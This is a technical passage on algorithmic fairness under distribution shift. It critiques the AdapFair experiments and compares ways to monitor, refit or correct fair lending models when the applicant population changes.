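In the revised paper, Huang and colleagues don't state outright which population supplied the data for AdapFair's flows, but several details suggest it was the target. They present easy retraining of the preprocessor after a shift as a main benefit of the method, and their comparison of what each method must retrain lists the preprocessor for AdapFair. Their statistics also include training data for women and for Alabama, which would have had no use if every method had learned only from the source.

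The 2024 version describes an earlier form of the Health experiment, in which Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on men and then fitted AdapFair's flows on women. Since AdapFair's loss includes a classification term, the fit also needed the women's labels. The training data contained 62,634 women, enough to train a new classifier.

So AdapFair had almost certainly learned from labelled target data when Huang and colleagues tested it, while FNF, CFair and fair PCA had learned only from source data. The table shows both this difference and the one they emphasize.

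| Method | Preprocessor trained with a classifier | Data for the preprocessor | Result on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNF | Yes | Source | Poor |
| CFair | Yes | Source | Struggled to stay fair |
| Fair PCA | No | Source | Struggled to stay fair |
| AdapFair | No, fitted to a fixed classifier | Target, almost certainly | Small gaps, little loss of accuracy |

The source of the data explains the result in every row, whereas joint training can't explain why fair PCA failed, since fair PCA doesn't use it. Huang and colleagues miss this exception because, as noted earlier, they wrongly list fair PCA among the methods that need joint optimization. Post-processing is another exception because it failed in Alabama even though it also leaves the classifier's training unchanged.

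Stan and Rostami's explanation in *Preserving Fairness in AI under Domain Shift* fits the table better. They blame "single-shot" training, in which a developer trains a model once on labelled data and then deploys it. Such a model can become unfair when the inputs change, no matter how its parts were trained.

Huang and colleagues may be making a narrower claim about FNF, which is that a jointly trained preprocessor can't be refitted alone, so a shift forces its owner to replace the classifier as well. But nothing in FNF prevents a separate refit, because a producer who wants to keep the classifier can leave out its updates during training. Huang and colleagues include this variant in the 2024 version of their own paper.

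Other differences between the methods make the results harder to interpret. AdapFair and FNF used a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, CFair used a network with layers of 64 and 32 units, and fair PCA used logistic regression. A classifier with curved boundaries can find group differences that a linear one misses, and any of these classifiers may be more or less accurate in a new population for reasons unrelated to the preprocessor. CFair also aims at equalized odds, so a large parity gap on the target may follow from its objective.

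AdapFair and FNF are the closest match, since Huang and colleagues used the same flow architecture and type of classifier for both. But the two still differ in the population the data came from, the fairness loss, and whether the classifier was trained together with the flows, so we can't tell which of these three caused any difference in results.

### Freezing AdapFair

The most direct check would be to fit AdapFair on the source, freeze it and apply it to the target, as in the tests of the other methods. If its gaps stayed small, either the fixed classifier or the comparison of scores would be protecting against the shift. If its gaps grew as FNF's did, AdapFair's success in the published test would be due to the target data.

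The second outcome seems more likely. In the earlier credit-score example, the scores in Ohio have a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. Suppose the fixed classifier approves everyone above 1. AdapFair can add 1 to group 0's scores and subtract 1 from group 1's, so that the lender approves half of each group. If group 1's mean in New York is 3, the lender using the frozen flows approves 84% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. This gap of 0.34 is the same as with frozen FNF. Subtracting 2 instead of 1 from group 1's scores restores parity without changing the classifier.

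A frozen flow followed by a fixed classifier is itself a fixed decision rule, so the impossibility result of Lechner and colleagues applies to it.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar check in 2024. They moved the means of a simulated dataset by 0.3 and found that AdapFair's accuracy and fairness changed less than those of an ordinary neural network in the same role. This is some evidence that flows make more robust preprocessors than ordinary networks, but the comparison did not include FNF, which also uses flows.

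### FNF without a classifier

A second check would isolate the effect of joint training by keeping the architecture and training data the same. With γ = 1, a producer fits FNF's flows without a classifier or labels, and a consumer then trains a classifier on the flows' output, still using source data. A tester would freeze the flows and the classifier, apply them to the target population, and compare the results with those of ordinary FNF, which trains the two together.

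Joint training would be at least part of the cause if the version with γ = 1 stayed fairer, but not if both versions became equally unfair. The bound on D under a shift contains neither γ nor a classifier, so it gives no reason to expect a difference. But the bound is only an upper limit, and the two versions may pair people differently, which could make one more vulnerable to a particular shift.

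The comparison would have to start from the same level of fairness. On the crime data, Balunović and colleagues found that raising γ from 0.02 to 0.90 reduced D from 0.70 to 0.23 and accuracy from 85% to 69%. A version with γ = 1 would therefore probably begin with a smaller D than ordinary FNF, so a tester could stop its training when D reaches the value for ordinary FNF. The γ = 1 version might also lead to a classifier that gives almost everyone the same prediction. Such a classifier has a small parity gap in any population, so the tester should report accuracy along with the gap.

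This check needs no new software. Balunović and colleagues have already used γ = 1 on law school data to estimate how much rejected applicants would have to raise their grades and test scores to be admitted.

### Refitting FNF to a fixed classifier

A third check would fit new FNF flows on labelled target data and place them in front of a fixed classifier from the source, as AdapFair does. If FNF then did as well as AdapFair, access to target data would explain the published results. If it still did worse, the difference would have to come from something else, most likely the loss, because both methods would use the same data and a fixed classifier.

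The revised paper leaves this comparison out, but Huang and colleagues ran it in 2024 on simulated data with two features. The shift moved the mean of each feature by 10 and raised their correlation from 0.2 to 0.7. They fitted new flows on the shifted data for all three methods in the table. For one version of FNF they also trained a new classifier together with the flows, and for the other they kept the classifier trained on the original data.

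| Method | Classifier after the shift | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, shifted data | Parity gap, original data | Parity gap, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNF | Trained with the new flows | 90.4% | 76.3% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FNF | Kept from the original data | 89.9% | 73.7% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| AdapFair | Kept from the original data | 88.7% | 89.1% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The two versions of FNF did about equally badly. The jointly trained version was 2.6 percentage points more accurate, but that difference is far too small to mean much because both versions' results varied so widely between runs. AdapFair was about 15 points more accurate than the version of FNF that also kept its old classifier, and its results varied much less.

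Fresh data was therefore not enough to make FNF work here, and keeping the classifier fixed didn't help either. The cause was probably optimization. A flow can exactly undo a shift of 10 by subtracting 10, so good solutions existed for both versions, but training often failed to find them. FNF relies on estimated densities and on a KL loss that grows very large when the groups barely overlap, and either could cause problems when features are so far from zero. AdapFair's loss uses only the scores and stays small even when the groups are completely separate.

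The 2024 experiment on men and women gave a similar result with real data. Huang and colleagues fitted flows on data from women, using a classifier trained on men. With AdapFair's loss, these flows did nearly as well as flows fitted to a classifier trained on women. With FNF's loss, both accuracy and fairness fluctuated substantially. Both methods had target data and a fixed classifier, so these shared conditions can't explain why AdapFair did better.

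## What to refit after a shift, and with what data

A preprocessor trained on data from the target population has a clear advantage over one that was not. A lender that moves to a new state therefore has to decide which parts of its system to refit and what data it needs about its new applicants to do so.

In the credit-score example, group 1's mean in New York has risen from 2 to 3, so the frozen encoders centre group 0's representations on 0 and group 1's on 1. With its old cut-off of 0, the lender approves 50% of group 0 and 84% of group 1. If it changes nothing and only monitors the results, it learns about this gap but doesn't close it.

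If the lender retrains only the classifier, it can learn how z relates to repayment in New York. But z stays the same, so D is still 0.383 for anyone else who uses it. For example, another company could set its cut-off at 0.5 and approve 31% of group 0 and 69% of group 1. The lender can't close its own approval gap by moving its cut-off either, because a larger share of group 1 lies above any value it picks. It could equalize approval rates by approving only people with z between −0.5 and 1.5, which is 62% of each group, but it would then refuse the applicants with the highest z.

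If the lender refits only the encoders, to x and x − 3, D falls to zero and the old classifier approves half of each group. This works only if z keeps its old meaning. Refitting a flow can reverse the scale of z, and refitting fair PCA can reorder its components. The lender can solve this problem by refitting the classifier as well, but then every other user of z must also retrain.

Finally, the lender can keep the encoders and the classifier unchanged and use a cut-off of 0 for group 0 and 1 for group 1. It then approves 50% of each group and makes the same decisions as with the refitted encoders, because x − 2 exceeds 1 exactly when x exceeds 3. But D remains 0.383 for other users of z.

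The table compares the five responses. The last column says whether the lender needs gradients from its existing classifier.

| Response | Restores | Leaves broken | Target features | Sensitive attributes | Target labels | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything and monitor | Nothing | Any gap that has opened | Yes, to run the system | Yes | Only for equalized odds | No |
| Refit the preprocessor | A small D for all users | Old classifiers, if z changes meaning | Yes | Yes | For equalized odds, or to suit an old classifier | Only to suit an old classifier |
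| Retrain the classifier | Accuracy on one task | D for all other users | Yes | Only with a fairness term | Yes | No |
| Refit both | A small D, and accuracy on one task | Other users' classifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless source labels still apply | No |
| Adjust the outputs | One fairness criterion for one classifier | D, and errors in ranking people | Scores may be enough | Yes, often in use too | Only for equalized odds | No |

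### Monitoring for harm to a group

A general drift test compares new applicants' features with those of earlier applicants. It would raise an alarm if both groups' scores rose by the same amount, even though the frozen encoders would still hide group membership. A fairness monitor instead tracks the gap between groups.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) for this. At each step, the monitor subtracts 0.11 (a tolerated gap of 0.1 plus a small margin) from the demographic parity gap and adds any excess to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total passes 0.1. The lender's gap of 0.34 would trigger the alarm at once. A steady gap of 0.13 adds only 0.02 each time, so the alarm comes at the sixth step.

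Narla tried the monitor on 21 combinations of model and dataset. In each case, Narla adjusted the model's cut-offs to try to reduce the gap, then simulated a shift that moved the gap 60% of the way back. The monitor flagged nine models within two steps of the shift, because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 0.1. It flagged five more after seven or eight steps and never flagged the other seven. Since the simulation fixed the size of each shift in advance, these results show how the monitor responds to a shift, but not how often real models drift.

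Monitoring equalized odds also requires labels. *KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to differences in error rates between groups of patients, and measures both the time between false alarms and the delay in detecting a real change. The paper describes this work as an initial probe, far from a validated clinical tool.

Overall performance is a poor substitute for these group measures because it can fall when only the mix of groups changes. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used CUSUM to track a model's sensitivity, the share of cancers it detects. After 100 batches of data, the researchers added more patients from two groups for which the model did worse, and the monitor quickly detected the fall in sensitivity. Nothing had changed within either group, so the differences between groups stayed the same. A lender can predict this kind of effect without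 new data by weighting each test record by its group's new share divided by its old share, as *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) does for a fixed model.

Explanations of a model's decisions can also mislead. *FMMO* (2026) reports experiments in which a standard method for ranking the most influential features produced largely the same ranking before and after a shift, while the false positive rate for the protected group rose substantially.

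In *DriftFair*, Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to separate harmful drift from harmless drift, so that a developer retrains only when necessary. Their method finds regions of the feature space where a model makes many errors and treats groups differently. It classifies a shift as harmful if the share of people in these regions grows, or a fairness measure gets worse, by more than a set margin. It then retrains the model with extra synthetic examples aimed at those regions.

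The evidence that this retraining helps is weak. Hulcelle and colleagues trained a model to predict home ownership in California and applied it to other states. Retraining raised its equal opportunity score (higher is fairer) only from 0.989 to 0.990, and accuracy stayed at 82.1%. For Florida, the unfair region the method found was based on just three records. The method also assumes covariate shift. If people with the same income and family size became less likely to own a home, errors could appear outside the regions it monitors, and detecting them would require new labels.

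### Choosing new cut-offs

Separate cut-offs for each group are easy to apply to a finished model, but they don't always help. Narla tested them on eight tasks, including lending, criminal justice and education. The cut-offs reduced the parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 0.2, and increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 0.05. In one near-fair model for agricultural loans, the gap rose from 0.009 to 0.031.

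Two measurement errors explain the five failures among the large gaps. Four failures came from very small groups, which determined the largest gap. In a test set of criminal defendants, for example, one group had seven members and another had one. When Narla counted only groups of at least 30 people, the adjustment helped in all four cases. The fifth failure involved a random forest that had almost memorized its training data. Cut-offs chosen on that data raised the gap from 0.235 to 0.363, while cut-offs chosen on data the model had not seen reduced it to 0.007. A lender in New York should therefore choose its cut-offs on new applicants and check that each group is large enough.

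An evaluation of the refitted model should also include each group's approval rate, as well as the gap between groups. For one consumer-loan model, adjusting the cut-offs nearly equalized predicted default rates between income groups, but raised them from under 4% overall to about 40% in every group, when only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. The cut-offs were also chosen to maximize balanced accuracy, so the fairness constraint may not have been the only cause of the increase.

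Choosing a sensible approval rate is harder without labels. A lender that knows its applicants' scores and groups can approve 10%, 50% or 90% of each group and achieve parity every time, but it can't tell which rate gives the fewest errors. Asiaee and Aryan show how to estimate this if only base rates have changed. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate each group's new base rate. Suppose the old classifier approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, and now approves 44% of a group. The group's base rate must be 0.4, since 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44.
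2. Correct each person's predicted chance of repayment, p, with Bayes' rule. The new value is w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)), where w₁ is the new base rate divided by the old one and w₀ is the same ratio for defaulters. If the base rate has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, a prediction of 0.6 becomes 0.5.
3. For each possible approval rate, find the cut-offs that produce it in both groups, and choose the rate with the lowest estimated error.

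In a simulation that swapped the base rates of two groups, from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.3, the method reduced the parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020 and lowered accuracy by about 2%. The equalized odds gap, which the shift had not changed, rose from 0.029 to about 0.15. On the Adult dataset, with artificially changed base rates, the parity gap fell from 0.189 to 0.013 and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%.

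Choosing new cut-offs without correcting the predictions did almost as well in the simulation, with a gap of 0.023. This makes sense because the correction doesn't change the order of people within a group. It can affect which approval rate the lender chooses, but not whom the lender approves at a given rate.

That choice goes wrong if the distribution of features within a label changes. In an earlier example, higher incomes in group 1 raised its base rate to 0.62 and its approval rate to 70%. The calculation in step 1 would estimate the base rate as (0.70 − 0.20)/0.60, or 0.83. The lender could still equalize approval rates, because it observes them directly, but it would greatly overestimate how many of the people it approves will repay.

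### Adding a correction to a frozen model

Group-specific cut-offs require each person's group when the system is in use. Țifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, point out that a lender often can't ask for an applicant's ethnicity before predicting a credit score. Their method leaves the old model f frozen and adds a small correction T, which depends only on the person's features:

new score = f(x) + T(x)

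An optimizer fits T to minimize the average difference between the new and old scores plus λ times a fairness penalty. Comparing the scores requires no labels, but the penalty requires the group membership of at least some people during fitting, and their labels if the aim is equalized odds. The method needs only outputs from the old model, so unlike AdapFair it works with a random forest.

Țifrea and colleagues prove that, for a family of simple models that includes linear and logistic regression, this objective differs only by a constant from the objective for training a whole new model with the same penalty, so nothing is lost by fitting a correction instead. In their experiments with neural networks, the two approaches gave similar combinations of error and fairness. Mapping out these combinations on Adult took 11.7 minutes with the correction and 85.4 minutes with full retraining.

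The correction did better than retraining when few people's groups were known. A model trained to predict and to be fair at the same time can overfit those few people. Stopping training early prevents this but makes the predictions worse, whereas a separate correction lets the developer control the two problems independently.

In the credit-score example, suppose T subtracts 1 from the score of anyone with x above 1.5. The lender then approves 50% of each group without separate cut-offs, although its encoders still need group membership as an input. The correction works because almost everyone with x above 1.5 belongs to group 1. T therefore uses x to identify the group, which is reliable only for the population used to fit T. If group 1's mean rises again, to 4, T still subtracts 1 and the lender approves 84% of the group.

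Țifrea and colleagues assume that all their data come from the same distribution and leave shifts to future work. A lender could refit T on New York applicants, and wouldn't need their labels if the goal were demographic parity. But the objective keeps the new scores close to the old ones, so if the old model has become inaccurate in New York, the correction will preserve most of its errors.

### Refitting without target labels

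Stan and Rostami refit the encoder and the classifier together, using labels from the source but only features and group membership from the target. They begin with ordinary adversarial training on the source. They then repeat the adversarial steps with people from the target and add a term that makes the two populations' representations alike. The full loss is

source prediction error + α × source fairness loss + β × target fairness loss + γ × distance between source and target

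The distance is a sliced Wasserstein distance. The algorithm projects both sets of representations onto a random line, computes the Wasserstein distance between the projections (which requires only sorting), and averages the results over many lines. If the populations overlap in z, a classifier trained on one may also work on the other.

In one test on Adult, the source was white people with more than 12 years of education and the target was non-white people with less than 12. A model trained only for accuracy on the source had a parity gap of 0.34 on the target, compared with 0.01 for the adapted model. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for high and low earners, was 63% for the first model and 62% for the adapted one.

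Other tests were less successful. When the target was people over 70 with little education, the gap fell from 0.90 to 0.01, but balanced accuracy was only 52%, barely above the 50% from giving everyone the same answer. On the smallest split of COMPAS, the adapted model had the largest possible gap, 1.00, because it gave a positive prediction to everyone of one sex and nobody of the other. Stan and Rostami suggest that distributions are hard to match with so little data.

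A difference in base rates also conflicts with the method's main assumption. In the first Adult test, 47% of the source and 9% of the target had high incomes. If the representations matched perfectly, the classifier would predict a high income for the same share of each population. A classifier that made no mistakes on the source would therefore predict a high income for 47% of the target, and its predictions would be wrong for at least 38% of the target.

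An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, avoid matching the populations as a whole. They use self-training, in which a model labels the target data itself and then learns from those labels:

1. Train a fair model on labelled source data, using the method of Madras and colleagues or CFair.
2. Use this model as a teacher to predict labels for unlabelled people, and keep the predictions it is confident about.
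3. Alter each person's data slightly, for example by changing the colours of a photograph, and train the model to predict the same label as before.
4. Make the updated model the new teacher and repeat.

Ordinary self-training may make predictions stable for one group but not another. An and colleagues therefore calculate the loss in step 3 separately for each combination of group and label, and give more weight to combinations with fewer confident predictions.

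Their proof assumes that the correct label for given features is the same in both populations, and that small alterations link the source and target people within each combination. Let c measure how well they are linked, with c greater than 3. Let g be the largest difference in the teacher's error rate between combinations, m the most that the new model may disagree with the teacher in any of them, and r the largest share of people in any combination whose prediction changes when their data are altered. Then

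equalized odds gap ≤ 2/(c − 1) × (g + m + c × r)

For example, if c is 5, g and m are each 0.05, and r is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.075. The teacher must also be wrong less than a third of the time in every combination.

The main experiment trained models to recognize gender in UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, and tested them on another collection, FairFace, with race as the sensitive attribute. The gaps are averages of the differences in true positive and true negative rates, in percentage points.

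| Method | Source accuracy | Source gap | Target accuracy | Target gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues, frozen | 93.2% | 2.4 | 74.4% | 9.8 |
| CFair, frozen | 92.5% | 4.8 | 73.5% | 7.3 |
| CFair, with populations matched in z | 90.9% | 4.4 | 74.6% | 5.3 |
| Madras and colleagues, ordinary self-training | 96.6% | 2.2 | 83.9% | 9.3 |
| Madras and colleagues, balanced self-training | 96.1% | 2.6 | 85.5% | 5.7 |

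Both frozen methods became less accurate and less fair on the new photographs. Ordinary self-training recovered about half of the lost accuracy but hardly reduced the fairness gap. Balancing the groups improved accuracy and reduced the gap. Matching the populations gave CFair a similarly small gap, but without the gain in accuracy.

The result depends on the alterations. When An and colleagues only cropped and flipped the photographs, accuracy on the target was 77.3%, but the gap was still small, at 4.3 points. For census data, they randomly changed the features, and a model trained in California became fairer in most other states, with slightly better accuracy. Such changes are harder to justify for loans, because a small reduction in income could turn someone who would repay into someone who would default, and the method would then train the model on a wrong label.

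Self-training can also reinforce mistakes. If people with the same income and credit history are less likely to repay in New York, the teacher will label some defaulters as repayers with high confidence, and nothing in the unlabelled data will correct these errors.

### When group membership is missing

Both of these methods require each person's group in the target data. If New York applicants don't report theirs, the lender can train a model on Ohio data to predict a person's group from their features. An adversary trained to tell the two states apart can make this model rely less on features that differ between them. The lender then trains a fair classifier on New York data, using the predicted groups in place of the real ones.

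Mistaken guesses shrink the measured gap. Suppose that, among people of the same group, the guess is unrelated to the lender's decision. Then

measured gap = true gap × |share of group 1 among people guessed to be in it − share of group 1 among everyone else|

If these shares are 80% and 20%, the lender measures 60% of the true gap, so a measured gap of 0.06 means a true gap of 0.10. A measured gap of zero still means the true gap is zero, as long as the guesses are better than chance.

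But the guess and the decision often depend on the same features. In the credit-score example, suppose the groups are equally large and the lender guesses group 1 for anyone with x above 1.5, which is right 93% of the time. It then applies the refitted encoders, x for guessed group 0 and x − 3 for guessed group 1, and approves anyone with z above 0. The approval rate is 50% in both guessed groups, but 43% in the real group 0 and 57% in the real group 1. Members of group 1 with scores below 1.5 are treated as group 0, and nearly all of them are approved because its cut-off is lower. A monitor that used the same guesses would not detect this gap.

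Even a small random sample of applicants who report their groups would help, because the lender could compare its guesses and decisions with their real groups.

### One representation for all tasks or one for each

A producer who refits a preprocessor must also decide how much group information to remove. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, argue that hiding the group from every possible classifier removes more than most consumers need. They measure dependence by the largest correlation that any function of the data can have with any function of the sensitive attribute. A classifier's predictions are one function of the data, so their dependence on the group can't exceed that of the data. For example, an applicant's preferred language might reveal their group but be useless for predicting repayment. The producer must remove it from a representation meant for all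 tasks but can keep it in one meant only for predicting repayment, since an accurate classifier wouldn't use it.

The preprocessor takes each person's features and group, and changes the features within a set limit. The producer trains it with the producer's own model, to keep that model accurate and make the model's predictions depend less on the group. In difficult tasks, the preprocessor may also change some training labels.

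Consumers will train different models from the producer's. Sohn and colleagues prove that a consumer's model also becomes fairer if the producer's model improves in fairness by more than a certain threshold. That threshold rises with, among other things, both models' errors on the transformed data and the size of the changes to the features and labels. The proof assumes that the producer's type of model is flexible enough to include the consumer's, and that predictions change smoothly with the features, which may not be true of decision trees. In tests with five types of model on Adult and two other census datasets, the method generally gave a slightly better balance of accuracy and fairness than its competitors. The results were more consistent without gradient boosting, which uses trees.

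This guarantee covers consumers who want accurate predictions for the intended task. It doesn't cover a malicious consumer, who could use the applicant's language to discriminate, or a consumer with a new task for which language matters. It also depends on new data coming from the same distribution as the training data.

To refit a preprocessor trained with its classifier after a shift, the producer needs labels from the new population for every task it supports. To refit a general representation, such as fair PCA or flows fitted without a classifier, the producer needs only features and group membership. A general representation is more practical for a producer with many consumers and few labels, even though each consumer loses some accuracy. A lender with one task and its own repayment records has less reason to accept that loss.
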